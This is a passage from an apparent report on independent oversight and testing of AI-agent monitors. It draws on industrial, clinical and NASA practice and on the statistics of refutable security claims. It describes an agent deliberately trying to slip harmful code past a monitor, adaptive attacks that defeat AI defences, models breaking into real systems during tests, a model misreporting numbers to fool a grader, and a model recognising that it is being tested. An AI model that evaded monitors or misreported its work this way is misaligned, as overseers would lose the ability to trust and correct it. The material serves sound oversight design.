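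### Severity and novelty in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the industrial standard for electronic safety systems, makes the independence of a safety assessor depend on how much harm a failure could cause. A late draft of the first edition by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 1997) sets these minimum levels:

| Typical consequence | Minimum independence | Stricter alternative |
|---|---|---|
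| Minor injury | Independent person | – |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person | Independent department |
| Several deaths | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation | – |

The stricter alternative is more appropriate when engineers lack experience with similar designs, the design is complex or new, the technology is new, or few design features are standard. AI agents currently meet all these conditions. The 2010 edition, quoted in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, uses the same steps for the four safety integrity levels, which set how reliable a safety function must be.

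A company's own experts can count as an "independent organisation" if their management and resources are separate from those of the main developers, according to explanatory text from the IEC in Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*. Such a team would satisfy the standard's highest level, but on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale it could not get the grade for an outside organisation.

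The standard requires the people who assess the safety system to be independent, but not the people who run it. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* describes a typical assessment, in which one or two people prepare for a few days and then spend a day or two on site, interviewing staff and checking a selection of documents. In the process industry, one assessment must take place before the plant starts up, and others follow at regular intervals, such as every five years. Five years would be far too long for an AI agent, because its operator may replace the underlying model several times a year.

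Lundteigen also writes that the 2010 edition does not permit artificial intelligence, because engineers can't specify, check or predict its behaviour well enough. A monitor built on a language model would therefore not qualify as a safety system under that edition. A third edition is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), sets separate independence levels for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment, so one safety system can need different degrees of independence for different tasks.

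### When a clinical trial needs an independent committee

A data monitoring committee is a group of experts who examine the results of a clinical trial while it is running and advise the sponsor, usually a drug company or a public agency, on whether to continue. The US Food and Drug Administration explains when to appoint one in *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (FDA, 2006). A newer draft, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2024), would replace this guidance once final.

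The 2006 guidance recommends a committee for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or serious illness. Other reasons to have one include signs that the treatment may be toxic, vulnerable patients such as children, and early results that could make it unethical to continue. Most studies don't need a committee. In a short trial of a painkiller, for example, it would add work and expense for little benefit, and the trial might end before the committee could act. If a short trial is dangerous, the sponsor can build in pauses so that a committee can review the results before more patients join.

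US regulations require a committee only for emergency research on patients without the usual informed consent. This is a clear example of the third premise, because the people who bear the risk have not agreed to it.

These committees are far from fully independent. The sponsor generally chooses the members, defines their task and pays them, much as Gujarat's factories hired their own auditors. But a trial sponsor has a reason to want a credible committee. If the sponsor hasn't seen the interim results, it can change the trial's design without anyone suspecting that it did so to get a better result. This matters to the sponsor because the FDA will consider that result when deciding whether to approve the drug. An AI company has less to gain from a credible monitor unless a regulator or a large customer bases a decision on the monitor's findings.

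### NASA's mission categories

NASA requires independent software checks for only some missions. *SWE-141* requires them for all human spaceflight, for projects that cost more than $1 billion, and for those with significant radioactive material. Projects that cost between $250 million and $1 billion need them if their payload is in one of the two classes with the least tolerance for risk. Cheaper projects in those classes need the checks if NASA gives the projects high priority, for example because they use unproven technology.

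An official can also add projects that the categories miss. This official used to be NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance, but in the latest version of the rule it is the head of the directorate responsible for the mission. The change gives the decision to someone with a stake in the mission's schedule and budget, although the Columbia investigators had wanted a stronger safety office. The fixed categories limit the effect of this change, since they apply whatever that official thinks. Even so, a project that NASA's central programme can't afford to check must pay for the work from its own budget or obtain a waiver.

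The rules for factories, clinical trials and space missions depend mainly on what could go wrong, which people can estimate beforehand. They don't require anyone to show that a particular company would hide bad news. AI rules could sensibly do the same, but they would need an additional condition for the fourth premise, because an AI system may be able to access its own monitor. The older rules had no reason to cover this, since a drug can't edit the records of its own trial.

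### AI rules in Europe and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. For most of these, the developer checks its own compliance, which the Act calls internal control. Biometric systems, such as some kinds of face recognition, are an exception. If the developer has fully applied official technical standards, it may choose between internal control and a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. If it hasn't, or no standards exist, it must use a notified body. Like IEC 61508, the Act requires more independence where there is less standardisation. But it doesn't increase independence with the severity of possible harm as IEC 61508 does, so software that could wrongly deny many people jobs or loans needs no outside assessor.

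The EU has a separate code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test these models, in addition to doing their own testing. They may skip the external evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is practical, but it means a shortage of evaluators can leave a dangerous model without an outside test.

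From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of such models. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The penalty for failing to have an audit is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest companies covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

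The Illinois auditor has some of the protection that embedded evaluators have had to negotiate. Wilson Sonsini reports that the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. But the developer still hires the auditor and can replace it the next year.

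A more serious weakness is that the auditor mostly checks whether a company has followed rules it wrote itself. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the whole law, but DLA Piper (2026) quotes wording that limits it to the section on safety frameworks, which are companies' own plans for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve such frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from other high-risk industries, and the median score was 18%. Companies often promised only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and an auditor can't find that a company broke a promise of that kind.

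The EU rules and the Illinois law require outside assessment from time to time, as IEC 61508 does, but neither puts an outsider in charge of a company's everyday monitoring. The Illinois thresholds have little to do with how an agent is used, so a company with $400 million in revenue is exempt even if its agent works on hospital equipment.

### The case against outside control

The people who build a system usually understand it best. The FDA warns that a very narrow definition of independence can exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, who are likely to have worked with sponsors before. For example, the statistician who designed a trial could help the trial's monitoring committee more than a stranger could, but once she has seen the interim results, she can't give unbiased advice on changing the trial. The FDA recommends that a statistician who analyses interim results for the committee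 stop helping to manage the trial. Similarly, an engineer from the coding-agent company could join the outside monitoring team for a year, provided she took no part in release decisions during that time.

An outside monitor may also respond too slowly. Suppose an agent begins copying 1,000 customer records a minute to a public website. In the September incident at OpenAI, a person was reviewing the alarm within 18 minutes. With the same response time, this agent would copy up to 18,000 records before the review began. If an outside firm took two hours to reach someone with the authority to stop the agent, it would copy 120,000 records in that time.

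Continuous outside monitoring also exposes more secrets than an occasional audit, because the monitoring firm would receive a steady flow of source code and customer data. This is a good reason to limit what data leaves the operator's premises, but the operator should not decide alone what the monitor needs to see, because it could then withhold embarrassing evidence.

When two organisations share a task, each may rely on the other to do it. Yokogawa notes that a plant's owner stays responsible for safety even after delegating the work, and that some owners don't know this. Suppose the coding-agent company's monitor misses 10% of harmful changes, and the company adds an outside monitor with the same miss rate. If the correlation between their misses is 0.44, about 5% of harmful changes get past both. But if the company then cuts its own monitoring staff, so that its monitor misses 25%, about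 8% get past both at the same correlation. The company would be paying for two monitors and missing only slightly less than the 10% it missed with one.

Finally, there aren't many qualified assessors. This is the best argument against requiring outside control for every system, because that would spread the good assessors thinly and bring in bad ones. It is a weaker argument against requiring it only for the most dangerous systems, which is where NASA concentrates its own limited staff. The shortage may also last longer if nobody has to hire assessors.

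The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives outsiders a smaller role, in which they complement internal safety work but don't replace it. They can confirm a developer's results, for example by repeating its tests, or check them with their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. They can also supply expertise the developer lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons. The developer decides when to involve them and how deeply.

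The Forum is right that outsiders can't replace a company's own safety staff, who have the knowledge and can act fastest. Its proposal to involve outsiders more the closer a model gets to a dangerous level of capability resembles the older industries' rules. But its principles for good assessments, which cover rigour, expertise, access and security, don't include a right to publish or to warn a regulator. An outsider who can report only to the developer helps with honest mistakes but does little about the first premise. The Forum presents its report as a description of current practice, not a standard, and its members are the companies that would give up control.

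### Dividing the work

Control of a monitor can be divided between organisations, as it is in clinical trials, but most of these objections assume that one organisation has to control all of it. If a patient in a trial develops a rare blood disorder that some drugs are known to cause, the sponsor can recognise a possible drug reaction from that single case and must report it to the FDA. But heart attacks are common among heart patients, so a single one is weak evidence that the drug caused it. Someone has to compare the rates in the treated and untreated groups, and the committee does this because the sponsor should not see the comparison.

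AI monitoring has the same two kinds of evidence. A deleted customer database is obvious from one session, and the operator should stop the agent at once. But if an agent disables tests in 2% of its sessions before an update and 3% after it, each case may have a plausible excuse, and only someone who compares many sessions would notice the change. An operator that has just released the update has little reason to make that comparison.

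| Function | Who controls it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking actions in real time | Operator | It can act fastest and knows the system best |
| Keeping the log | Outside custodian | The operator could remove evidence |
| Setting thresholds | Outsider sets the limits; the operator may be stricter | The operator gains from fewer alarms |
| Auditing | Outsider, on sessions drawn at random | The operator could choose the easy ones |
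| Reporting | Outsider, without needing consent | The operator gains from silence |

This division avoids delays in an emergency, because the outsider never has to approve an emergency stop. It also reduces leaks, since auditors can read sampled sessions on the operator's premises while the custodian holds only encrypted copies. To keep the outsider informed, the operator's engineers can explain the system in an open meeting and leave before the outsider discusses the findings, as sponsors of clinical trials do with monitoring committees.

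Sampling helps with the shortage of assessors. Suppose 5% of the alarms that the operator's staff dismiss should not have been dismissed. An auditor who rereads a random 60 dismissed alarms has a 95% chance of drawing at least one that was wrongly dismissed. If the auditor recognises only four out of five such mistakes, the chance of finding one is still 91%. A small team can manage 60 alarms a month.

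Giving an outsider control of the alarm threshold isn't enough, because the operator can still change how the monitor scores behaviour. For example, if the outsider requires an alarm whenever the suspicion score exceeds 0.8, the operator could update the monitor's model so that behaviour that used to exceed 0.8 now scores 0.7. Many alarms would disappear even though the threshold stayed the same. The outsider should therefore set a maximum miss rate and check that the monitor stays below it, using test cases that the operator hasn't seen. The operator should also have to review alarms by a deadline, because a sensitive monitor is useless if nobody reads its output.

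The division is also inadequate when harm is irreversible. If the operator ignores an alarm, the outsider may not find out until the next audit, and can then only report it. For the most dangerous uses, the outsider needs a limited power to stop the agent under conditions both sides have agreed in advance. Two suitable conditions would be that log entries stop arriving or that the miss rate on the hidden test cases exceeds the limit. A small program can check both automatically, so the outsider doesn't need staff on duty all night.

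### The coding-agent company at low and high stakes

Suppose the agent works only on the company's internal website and can't reach customer data, and staff can restore any earlier version within an hour. It makes 100 harmful changes a month, of which 10 get past the monitor, and each miss costs $2,000 to repair. The head of product still gains from not reporting the misses, but the faults soon become visible and the company pays for them. An outside arrangement that cost $30,000 a month and halved the misses would save only $10,000 a month in repairs. The company should keep control of the monitor and put the monitor and its log beyond the agent's reach. A colleague from another team could review the setup once a year, which roughly corresponds to IEC 61508's independent person.

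Suppose the same agent changes the software in hospital drug pumps. The monitor still misses 10 harmful changes a month, and one in a thousand missed changes causes $50 million of harm, including deaths. The expected harm is $500,000 a month. Hiring the outsider would halve the misses, preventing $250,000 of that harm for the same $30,000. But if hospitals trace only half of these failures to the agent, and the company pays for a fifth of the harm from those, the company would save only $25,000. It would lose money by hiring the outsider, so this decision should not be left to the company.

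The first three premises now hold, and IEC 61508 would call for at least an independent department. Because the agent is complex and new, an independent organisation would be more appropriate. The company would still block dangerous changes itself. An outside body would keep the log, set the maximum miss rate and audit a random sample of sessions. The hospitals could choose this body, and the company could pay it a fixed fee. It could warn the hospitals and the medical regulator directly. It could also pause the agent under the agreed conditions, and during a pause the pumps would keep running on software that had already passed its checks.

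The company should agree to all this before it gives the agent access to the pump software. Once hospitals depend on the agent's updates, every pause will delay repairs they are waiting for, and the head of product will have a much better argument against letting an outsider order a pause.

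## What the claim that a design is more secure says

Once the coding-agent company has a new monitor, it will want to tell the hospitals that its agent is now more secure. The hospitals couldn't check that statement, and no test result could show it to be false, because it doesn't specify which attacks the company has in mind, what harm it expects to prevent or which design it is comparing with the new one. A *security claim* is a statement that a design resists a specified threat to a specified degree, or better than a specified baseline.

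### What observation can refute

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley treats a secure system as one that will avoid bad outcomes, such as a break-in, and assumes only that we can recognise a bad outcome when it happens. A single break-in then shows that a system was insecure, but no number of years without one shows that it is secure, because a break-in may still come later.

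A claim that some measure is *necessary* for security can't be refuted, whether or not it is true. For example, the claim that a secure password must have at least eight characters means that every shorter password is insecure. Refuting it would require showing that some shorter password is secure, and no observation can show that any password is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but a believer in longer passwords can always answer that no one has attacked the account yet.

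The claim that a measure is *sufficient* is easier to refute. It means that every system with the measure is secure, so one successful attack refutes it. Anderson's tiger teams refuted such a claim each time they got into a military computer. One missed change would refute the claim that a monitor stops every harmful change. By contrast, no record of good behaviour by an unsupervised agent could refute the claim that an AI agent is safe only if a person approves each step, even though that claim sounds more cautious.

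The argument is sound, but only because the claim has no time limit. Nobody can refute the claim that a thief will one day guess Herley's password, but fifteen years without a thief guessing it refute the claim that one would do so within ten.

### Why precautions accumulate

A new attack gives people a reason to add a precaution. In Herley's view, no possible observation gives them a reason to drop one, so the list of precautions can only grow, and any that never worked stay on it.

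It can grow until nobody could follow it. Security advice has long told people to choose random passwords, never to use one twice and never to write one down. Herley, in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, a set of slides, works out what this would demand of someone with 100 accounts. Suppose each password contains 40 random bits, as much as eight characters drawn at random from a set of 32. The passwords alone come to 4,000 bits. The person must also remember which password belongs to which account, and there are 100 × 99 × 98 × … × 1 ways to match them, written 100!. The total is

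100 × 40 + log₂(100!) ≈ 4,000 + 525 = 4,525 bits

This is equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 places of pi.

The advice became impossible to follow because people mistook sufficient precautions for necessary ones. For example, using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a thief from using a password stolen from one site to get into accounts at others. People then treated it as necessary, and did the same with the rest of the list. Each precaution may work by itself even though nobody can follow them all.

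Useless precautions do the most damage when they take up people's time repeatedly. Engineers design and check a method of exchanging secret keys once, but a password rule takes up users' time for as long as it lasts. Human review of an agent's work also takes up reviewers' time every day. If the coding-agent company added a compulsory check after each incident and never dropped one, its reviewers would have less and less time for serious alarms. The company would also have no good way to decide which check to drop first. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts differed greatly over which advice was most important for ordinary users.

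### Claims of improvement

Most people who recommend a precaution would say only that it helps. Herley argues that this can be just as hard to refute. Suppose that people who take the precaution suffer as many break-ins as people who don't. Its defenders have three reasonable replies:

- It may be a backup. Passengers with and without lifeboats fare equally well until the ship sinks.
- Attackers may have ignored the weakness because they had an easier way in.
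- The attack may be too rare to show up. If it hits one user in a million each year, a fair comparison would need millions of users over several years.

Any of these may be true, so the comparison settles nothing. Herley's remedy is to state beforehand the conditions under which the precaution should make a visible difference. For lifeboats, that means comparing only ships that sank. If just as many passengers drowned on the ships with lifeboats, the claim that lifeboats save lives in a sinking is false. A refutable claim has the form

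outcome with the measure, under stated conditions, is better than outcome without it, under the same conditions

The claim that one design is more secure than another can therefore be tested under a fixed threat model, even if some readers conclude from Herley's argument that security claims are untestable. If two monitors face an adversary with the same knowledge, access and resources, and the new one misses as many harmful changes as the old, then it is no better against that adversary, whatever happens in future. Testers can stage the attack without waiting for a real one, but the result covers only the adversary they chose.

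### Security as a science

*Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) surveys a decade of calls to make security research more scientific and finds little agreement on what that would involve. Its own standard comes largely from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if observations could contradict it.

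According to the survey, security researchers often confuse statements that are true by definition with statements about the world. For example, if "more secure" just means "longer", a 128-bit key is more secure than a 64-bit key by definition, but we learn nothing about break-ins from that. Both keys might be too short to stop anyone, or the attacker might steal the key instead of guessing it. The claim becomes informative only when someone specifies an attack that the longer key makes much harder.

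Untested assumptions can also last a long time. In the late 1970s, researchers recommended that passwords include digits and special characters, expecting that people would then choose nearly random ones. Another recommendation was to store passwords only in scrambled form, which made it hard to see what people chose. It took about three decades for measurements to show that the rules didn't have the expected effect. In IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), Herley says that the mistake was forgivable, but that going decades without feedback was avoidable. He advises managers to ask what evidence would convince them that a policy is wrong.

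The history of passwords also shows that Herley exaggerates when he says that no observation can justify dropping a precaution. Many organisations made staff change their passwords regularly, partly to lock out anyone who had stolen an old one. Herley and van Oorschot describe a 2010 experiment which found that many new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones. This finding could not refute the claim that regular changes are necessary for security, but it removed a main reason for believing it. In 2017 NIST advised against compulsory regular changes.

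In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) reply that the survey relies on an outdated philosophy of science. Meteorologists can't create hurricanes for an experiment, and biologists more often explain mechanisms than refute universal laws. They argue that a science needs structured observation, which includes case studies as well as experiments. They also deny that refuting evidence is always decisive.

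Spring and colleagues are right that refutation is too narrow a test of what counts as science. But whether or not security is a science, a hospital deciding whether to give the agent access to its drug pumps needs to know which result would count as a failure. Spring and colleagues recommend making claims explicit, and their doubt about decisive refutations is another reason to do so. If the new monitor did badly in a trial, its supplier could blame incomplete logs or harmless changes that the testers had labelled as harmful. Either excuse might be true, and it would be easier to judge if both sides had agreed beforehand on what a valid trial required.

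### What a formal proof adds

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including those no tester has tried. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. It was the first operating-system kernel to be formally verified. According to *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024), the proof is 200,000 lines long and covers 8,700 lines of code. seL4's developers proved that the kernel does what its specification describes and nothing more, and that programs can't read or change data without permission.

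In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the early work has already changed the contents of the cache, a small, fast memory, and this affects how long later operations take. A hostile program can time those operations to work out another program's secrets, even if the kernel has no errors.

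The seL4 project's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that the confidentiality proof holds only for the channels included in the hardware model, which leaves out timing channels. The theorem was therefore still true after Spectre, which refuted the broader belief that secrets could not leak from a computer running seL4. Böhme's description of Spectre as violating seL4's guarantee of confidentiality is less exact.

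The proof is still very valuable because a formal guarantee, as Herley and van Oorschot put it, "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". For seL4, these include that the hardware works as described, that about 340 lines of low-level code are correct on one type of processor, and that 1,200 lines of start-up code load the kernel properly. An auditor can examine these assumptions much more easily than a whole operating system.

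Researchers can also shorten the list of assumptions. Klein (2009) had to assume that the compiler, which translates the code for the processor, made no mistakes, but later work removed that assumption for some processors. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that a proof against timing leaks is under way. The proof relies on processors that can clear the traces one program leaves before another runs. Earlier tests found that common x86 and Arm processors lacked some of the necessary instructions, but a newer research processor has them.

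The coding-agent company could prove that its small program stops the agent when log entries no longer arrive, but it could not prove that its monitor recognises harmful code changes, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful change. The company has to test that second claim, so it has to state it in a way that a test could refute.

### The parts of a refutable claim

The table lists excuses a supplier might make if its new monitor did badly in a test. Each excuse works only if the claim that the design is more secure left something out, so the excuses show what such a claim needs.

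| Excuse after a bad result | What the claim should have stated |
|---|---|
| "It's still better than having no monitor." | The old and new designs |
| "No monitor could stop an attacker that capable." | The threat model |
| "Those changes weren't really harmful." | The harm counted |
| "It missed more, but it raised fewer false alarms." | The measure |
| "It's still slightly better." | The margin |
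| "The staff weren't using it properly." | The conditions of use |
| "One bad test doesn't prove anything." | The observation that would count against it |

The threat model has to be specific, so it should state what the adversary knows, what it can reach and how many attempts it gets. Herley warns against phrases such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker", because nobody can establish whether an attacker was motivated enough. The threat model should leave the choice of attacks open, since a real adversary will adapt to the new design. For example, Xia's gate with independent meters stopped nearly all unsafe requests under an attack designed for the ordinary gate, but let most of them through once the attacker could design attacks for the new gate.

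The harm counted should be the harm people want to prevent. Herley and van Oorschot criticise studies that judge security warnings by how many users obey them, without checking whether obedience prevents any harm. Böhme gives an example of a harm that nobody had thought to count. Google's Markup tool let Android users crop images, but in 2023 researchers found that the part cut off was still in the file. If someone had cropped a photograph to hide a credit card number, a tester who looked only at the picture would have passed the tool, even though the number could still be recovered from the file.

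Few people write claims this carefully without pressure. Herley and van Oorschot mention a workshop whose organisers tried for three years to make authors state their hypotheses explicitly. They had almost no success, because enforcing the rule would have left the workshop without papers. A company selling a product has even less reason to do this voluntarily, so its customers or a regulator will probably have to require it.

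### Three vague claims rewritten

Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot give "Passwords should be as strong as possible" as an example of a slogan too vague to guide action. A company could claim instead that raising the minimum length from eight characters to twelve will at least halve the share of staff passwords that a thief can recover. The claim assumes that the thief has stolen the file of scrambled passwords and can make 100 trillion guesses, and that staff choose their own passwords and have followed the new rule for six months. It fails if the share falls by less than half. It doesn't cover a thief who records what people type, whom a longer password wouldn't stop.

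Suppose a company says, "Our logs are tamper-proof." Under the old design, an administrator with the signing key can change any entry without detection. Under the new one, the operator sends the log's root to an outside witness every five minutes. The company could claim that, if the witness is honest and keeps its copies safe, the monthly audit will detect any change the same administrator makes to an entry the witness's copy covers. The claimed improvement is from all such changes going undetected to none, so a single undetected change would refute the claim.

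"A person must approve everything the agent does" is a claim of necessity, so no observation could refute it. The company could instead claim that adding human approval to its AI monitor at least halves the number of commands that delete or expose customer data on live servers. This claim would apply to an agent that makes honest mistakes and reviewers who handle no more than 50 requests a day. It would be refuted if a trial with planted mistakes showed a smaller reduction. Testing it could show the company that its reviewers approve nearly everything and would be more useful elsewhere, whereas the original claim could only be a reason to keep the approval step.

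### The coding-agent company's claim

The company can replace "our agent is more secure" with the claim that its new monitor cuts the miss rate from 10% to at most 5%, with a false-alarm rate no higher than 1%, against a stated adversary.

| Part | What the company states |
|---|---|
| Old design | The present monitor, from the agent's own model family |
| New design | A monitor from another developer, reading the same log |
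| Threat model | The agent, misbehaving on purpose. It knows which monitor it faces, chooses what to change and when, and gets 20 practice attempts against each monitor. It can't alter the log, the monitor or the alarm threshold |
| Harm counted | Code changes that delete or expose customer data, disable a test or weaken access controls |
| Measure | The share of harmful changes that raise no alarm before release, and the share of harmless changes that raise one |
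| Margin | Misses fall from 10% to at most 5%, with false alarms at no more than 1% for both monitors |
| Conditions of use | The present version of the agent. A harmful change missing from the log counts as a miss |
| Counts against it | In a trial large enough to tell 5% from 10%, on changes neither developer has seen, the new monitor exceeds either limit or the old one does not miss about 10% |

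The limit on false alarms applies to both monitors because the supplier could otherwise reduce misses by lowering the alarm threshold. Whether a 5% miss rate is low enough for drug pumps is a separate question that depends on the harm a missed change could do.

The company would also have to retest the old monitor. Its 10% miss rate came from the ordinary mix of harmful changes, and an agent that chose its changes carefully might get many more past it. Suppose the old monitor missed 40% against this adversary and the new one missed 15%. That would be a large improvement, but the company's claim would still be false. The company would have to state a new claim and test it on fresh cases, because changing the original to fit the result would allow the excuses the table was meant to rule out.

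## Testing and refuting the claim

The coding-agent company claims that its new monitor has a miss rate of at most 5%, down from 10%, and a false alarm rate of at most 1%. A trial can refute this claim only if nobody can adjust the trial to suit the result. Most rules for a fair trial exist to prevent such adjustments, which people can make without noticing.

### Running a fair trial

Before testing starts, the company writes down the claim, the number of cases and the result that would count as failure, and gives the hospitals a dated copy. Otherwise the company could stop testing after a lucky run, or decide later that false alarms matter less than it had thought.

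The testers then plant known faults by writing harmful changes and mixing them with harmless ones. They can't calculate a miss rate from real logs alone, because nobody knows how many harmful changes went unnoticed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It reported three incidents, but there was a fourth in transcripts that the search had left out. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

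Planted faults have to resemble real ones. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a statistically valid test needs cases drawn at random from the mix the system will encounter in use, an accurate copy of the real environment, and a correct way to decide whether the system passed each case.

Both monitors should examine the same changes, since otherwise one might do better only because its changes were easier. Anthropic replayed three of its incidents through several monitors. Filters designed to stop hacking would have blocked all three, while the monitor in its coding product would have dealt with two.

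The company should count harmful changes that get through, not individual actions. In one incident in the replay, the coding product's monitor would have denied only 55% of the model's actions, but Anthropic expected those denials to prevent the harm because the model usually gave up its attack once blocked.

The people who plant the changes and judge the results should not have designed either monitor, and they should not depend on the company for their pay. Graders should label each change as harmful or harmless before any monitor sees it, and they should not know which monitor raised which alarm.

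Even a disinterested grader can be misled. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that an automated grader marked some runs by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 as cheating. The model's explanations were so plausible that peralice at first blamed faults in the grader, but the model had misreported numbers in its own code. Graders should look at what a change does and ignore the agent's account of it.

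The testers report misses and false alarms together for both monitors. A new monitor would fail with 4% misses and 3% false alarms, or with 6% misses and no false alarms.

### How many cases the trial needs

Suppose the old monitor really misses 10% of harmful changes and the new one 5%. With 40 harmful changes each, the testers would expect four misses and two, and luck could easily reverse the order. The usual formula for the number of independent cases per monitor is

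n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 10%, p₂ is 5% and p̄ is their average, 7.5%. The 1.96 keeps the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist, in either direction, to 5%. The 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The answer is about 435 harmful changes for each monitor. Smaller differences take far more, and telling 10% from 7.5% would take about 2,000.

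The claim requires the new monitor to beat the old one and to miss at most 5% of changes, which allows 21 misses out of 435. The table shows how often a monitor would pass.

| True miss rate | Chance of missing 21 or fewer of 435 |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | 94% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 6% | 18% |
| 7.5% | 2% |
| 10% | Under 0.1% |

A monitor whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit fails the test about half the time, so a sensible supplier would promise less than it expects to deliver. The hospitals could be stricter and ask for 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 5%. The monitor could then miss only about 14. Either pass mark is defensible if the company chooses it before the test.

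Testers need a separate sample of harmless changes to measure the false alarm rate. If 1,000 of these changes trigger four or fewer alarms, the testers can be 95% confident that the true false alarm rate is below 1%.

Testing both monitors on the same changes can reduce the number of changes needed. Only changes that one monitor catches and the other misses reveal a difference between them. Monitors that share blind spots are less useful together, but they disagree less often, which reduces the noise in the comparison. If their misses had a correlation of 0.44, about 260 shared changes would be enough.

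### Perfect scores and near-duplicates

Suppose the new monitor misses nothing in n independent cases. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The testers can therefore rule out miss rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. That limit is 5% for 60 cases and 1% for 300.

The approximation breaks down for very small samples, but the exact formula still works. A monitor that caught all three of Anthropic's replayed incidents could still have a miss rate as high as 63%. Anthropic's newest monitors also have an advantage on these incidents because engineers built the monitors after learning what had happened.

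Both calculations require independent cases. Ten copies of one harmful change with different file names are closer to one case than to ten. Suppose the testers make m versions of each scenario, and results within a scenario have a correlation of r. Then N cases are worth only

N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones, by the same arithmetic that shrinks a panel of similar reviewers.

Anthropic used 12 scenarios to measure how often its models reasoned in a biased way, and ran each five times, or 60 runs per model. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario were 0.5, those 60 runs would give as much information as 20 independent ones. If runs of the same scenario always ended the same way, they would give only as much as 12. Anthropic graded severity on a scale, but if it had counted failures and found none, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 5% for 60 independent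 runs, 14% for 20 and 22% for 12.

If the coding-agent company built its 435 changes from 87 scenarios with five versions each, they would provide only as much information as 145 independent changes, assuming the same correlation. The trial's chance of detecting a real halving of the miss rate would fall from 80% to about 37%. To restore the 80% chance, the testers would need 261 scenarios with five versions each, or 435 scenarios with one version each.

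Near-duplicate tests also share any defect in the original. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The set consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios, and the model had shown that it recognised all three as tests, so Anthropic distrusted the whole set.

### Opponents who adapt

A fixed set of attacks measures how well a defence handles past attacks. Developers can tune a defence to a published set, but it may still fail against an attacker who studies it and tries something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) re-tested twelve published AI defences with attacks adapted to each. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had reported almost no successful attacks.

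The company's threat model gives the agent 20 practice attempts. If the agent learns nothing from them and each has an independent 5% chance of getting past the monitor, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If the monitor misses 10% of attempts instead, that chance rises to 88%. An agent that learns could repeat whatever worked, so the testers should measure the miss rate after letting it practise.

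Testers can't easily use the same cases for both monitors, because changes designed to get past the old monitor would make the new one look better than it is. They need 435 changes designed against each monitor, and should judge each monitor on its own set. They can use the same cases for both only when they test for accidental mistakes.

An attack can fail because the defence is good or because the attackers are weak. Nasr and colleagues argue that attackers in a test should know the defence's design and have a lot of computing power, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence. If a cluster of ordinary processors could break a defence in a day, they would not count the computation required as protection.

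The company's claim covers a narrower adversary that gets only 20 attempts. The testers should keep to that limit in the scored part of the trial, but they should have full documentation and as much time and computing power as they need to plan those attempts, because a future agent may plan better than they do. If the testers run out of money while they still have ideas to try, their failure is weak evidence for the claim.

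The company can also measure the testers' skill by having someone else weaken copies of the monitor in ten known ways and counting how many weaknesses the testers find. Suppose there is an even chance that the real monitor has a serious weakness. If testers who find nine weaknesses in ten find none in it, that chance falls to 9%. If they usually find one in ten, it falls only to 47%. This partly answers Anderson's objection that a failed attack depends too much on the team's skill, though only for the kinds of weakness that someone thought to plant.

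### Failures too rare to test for

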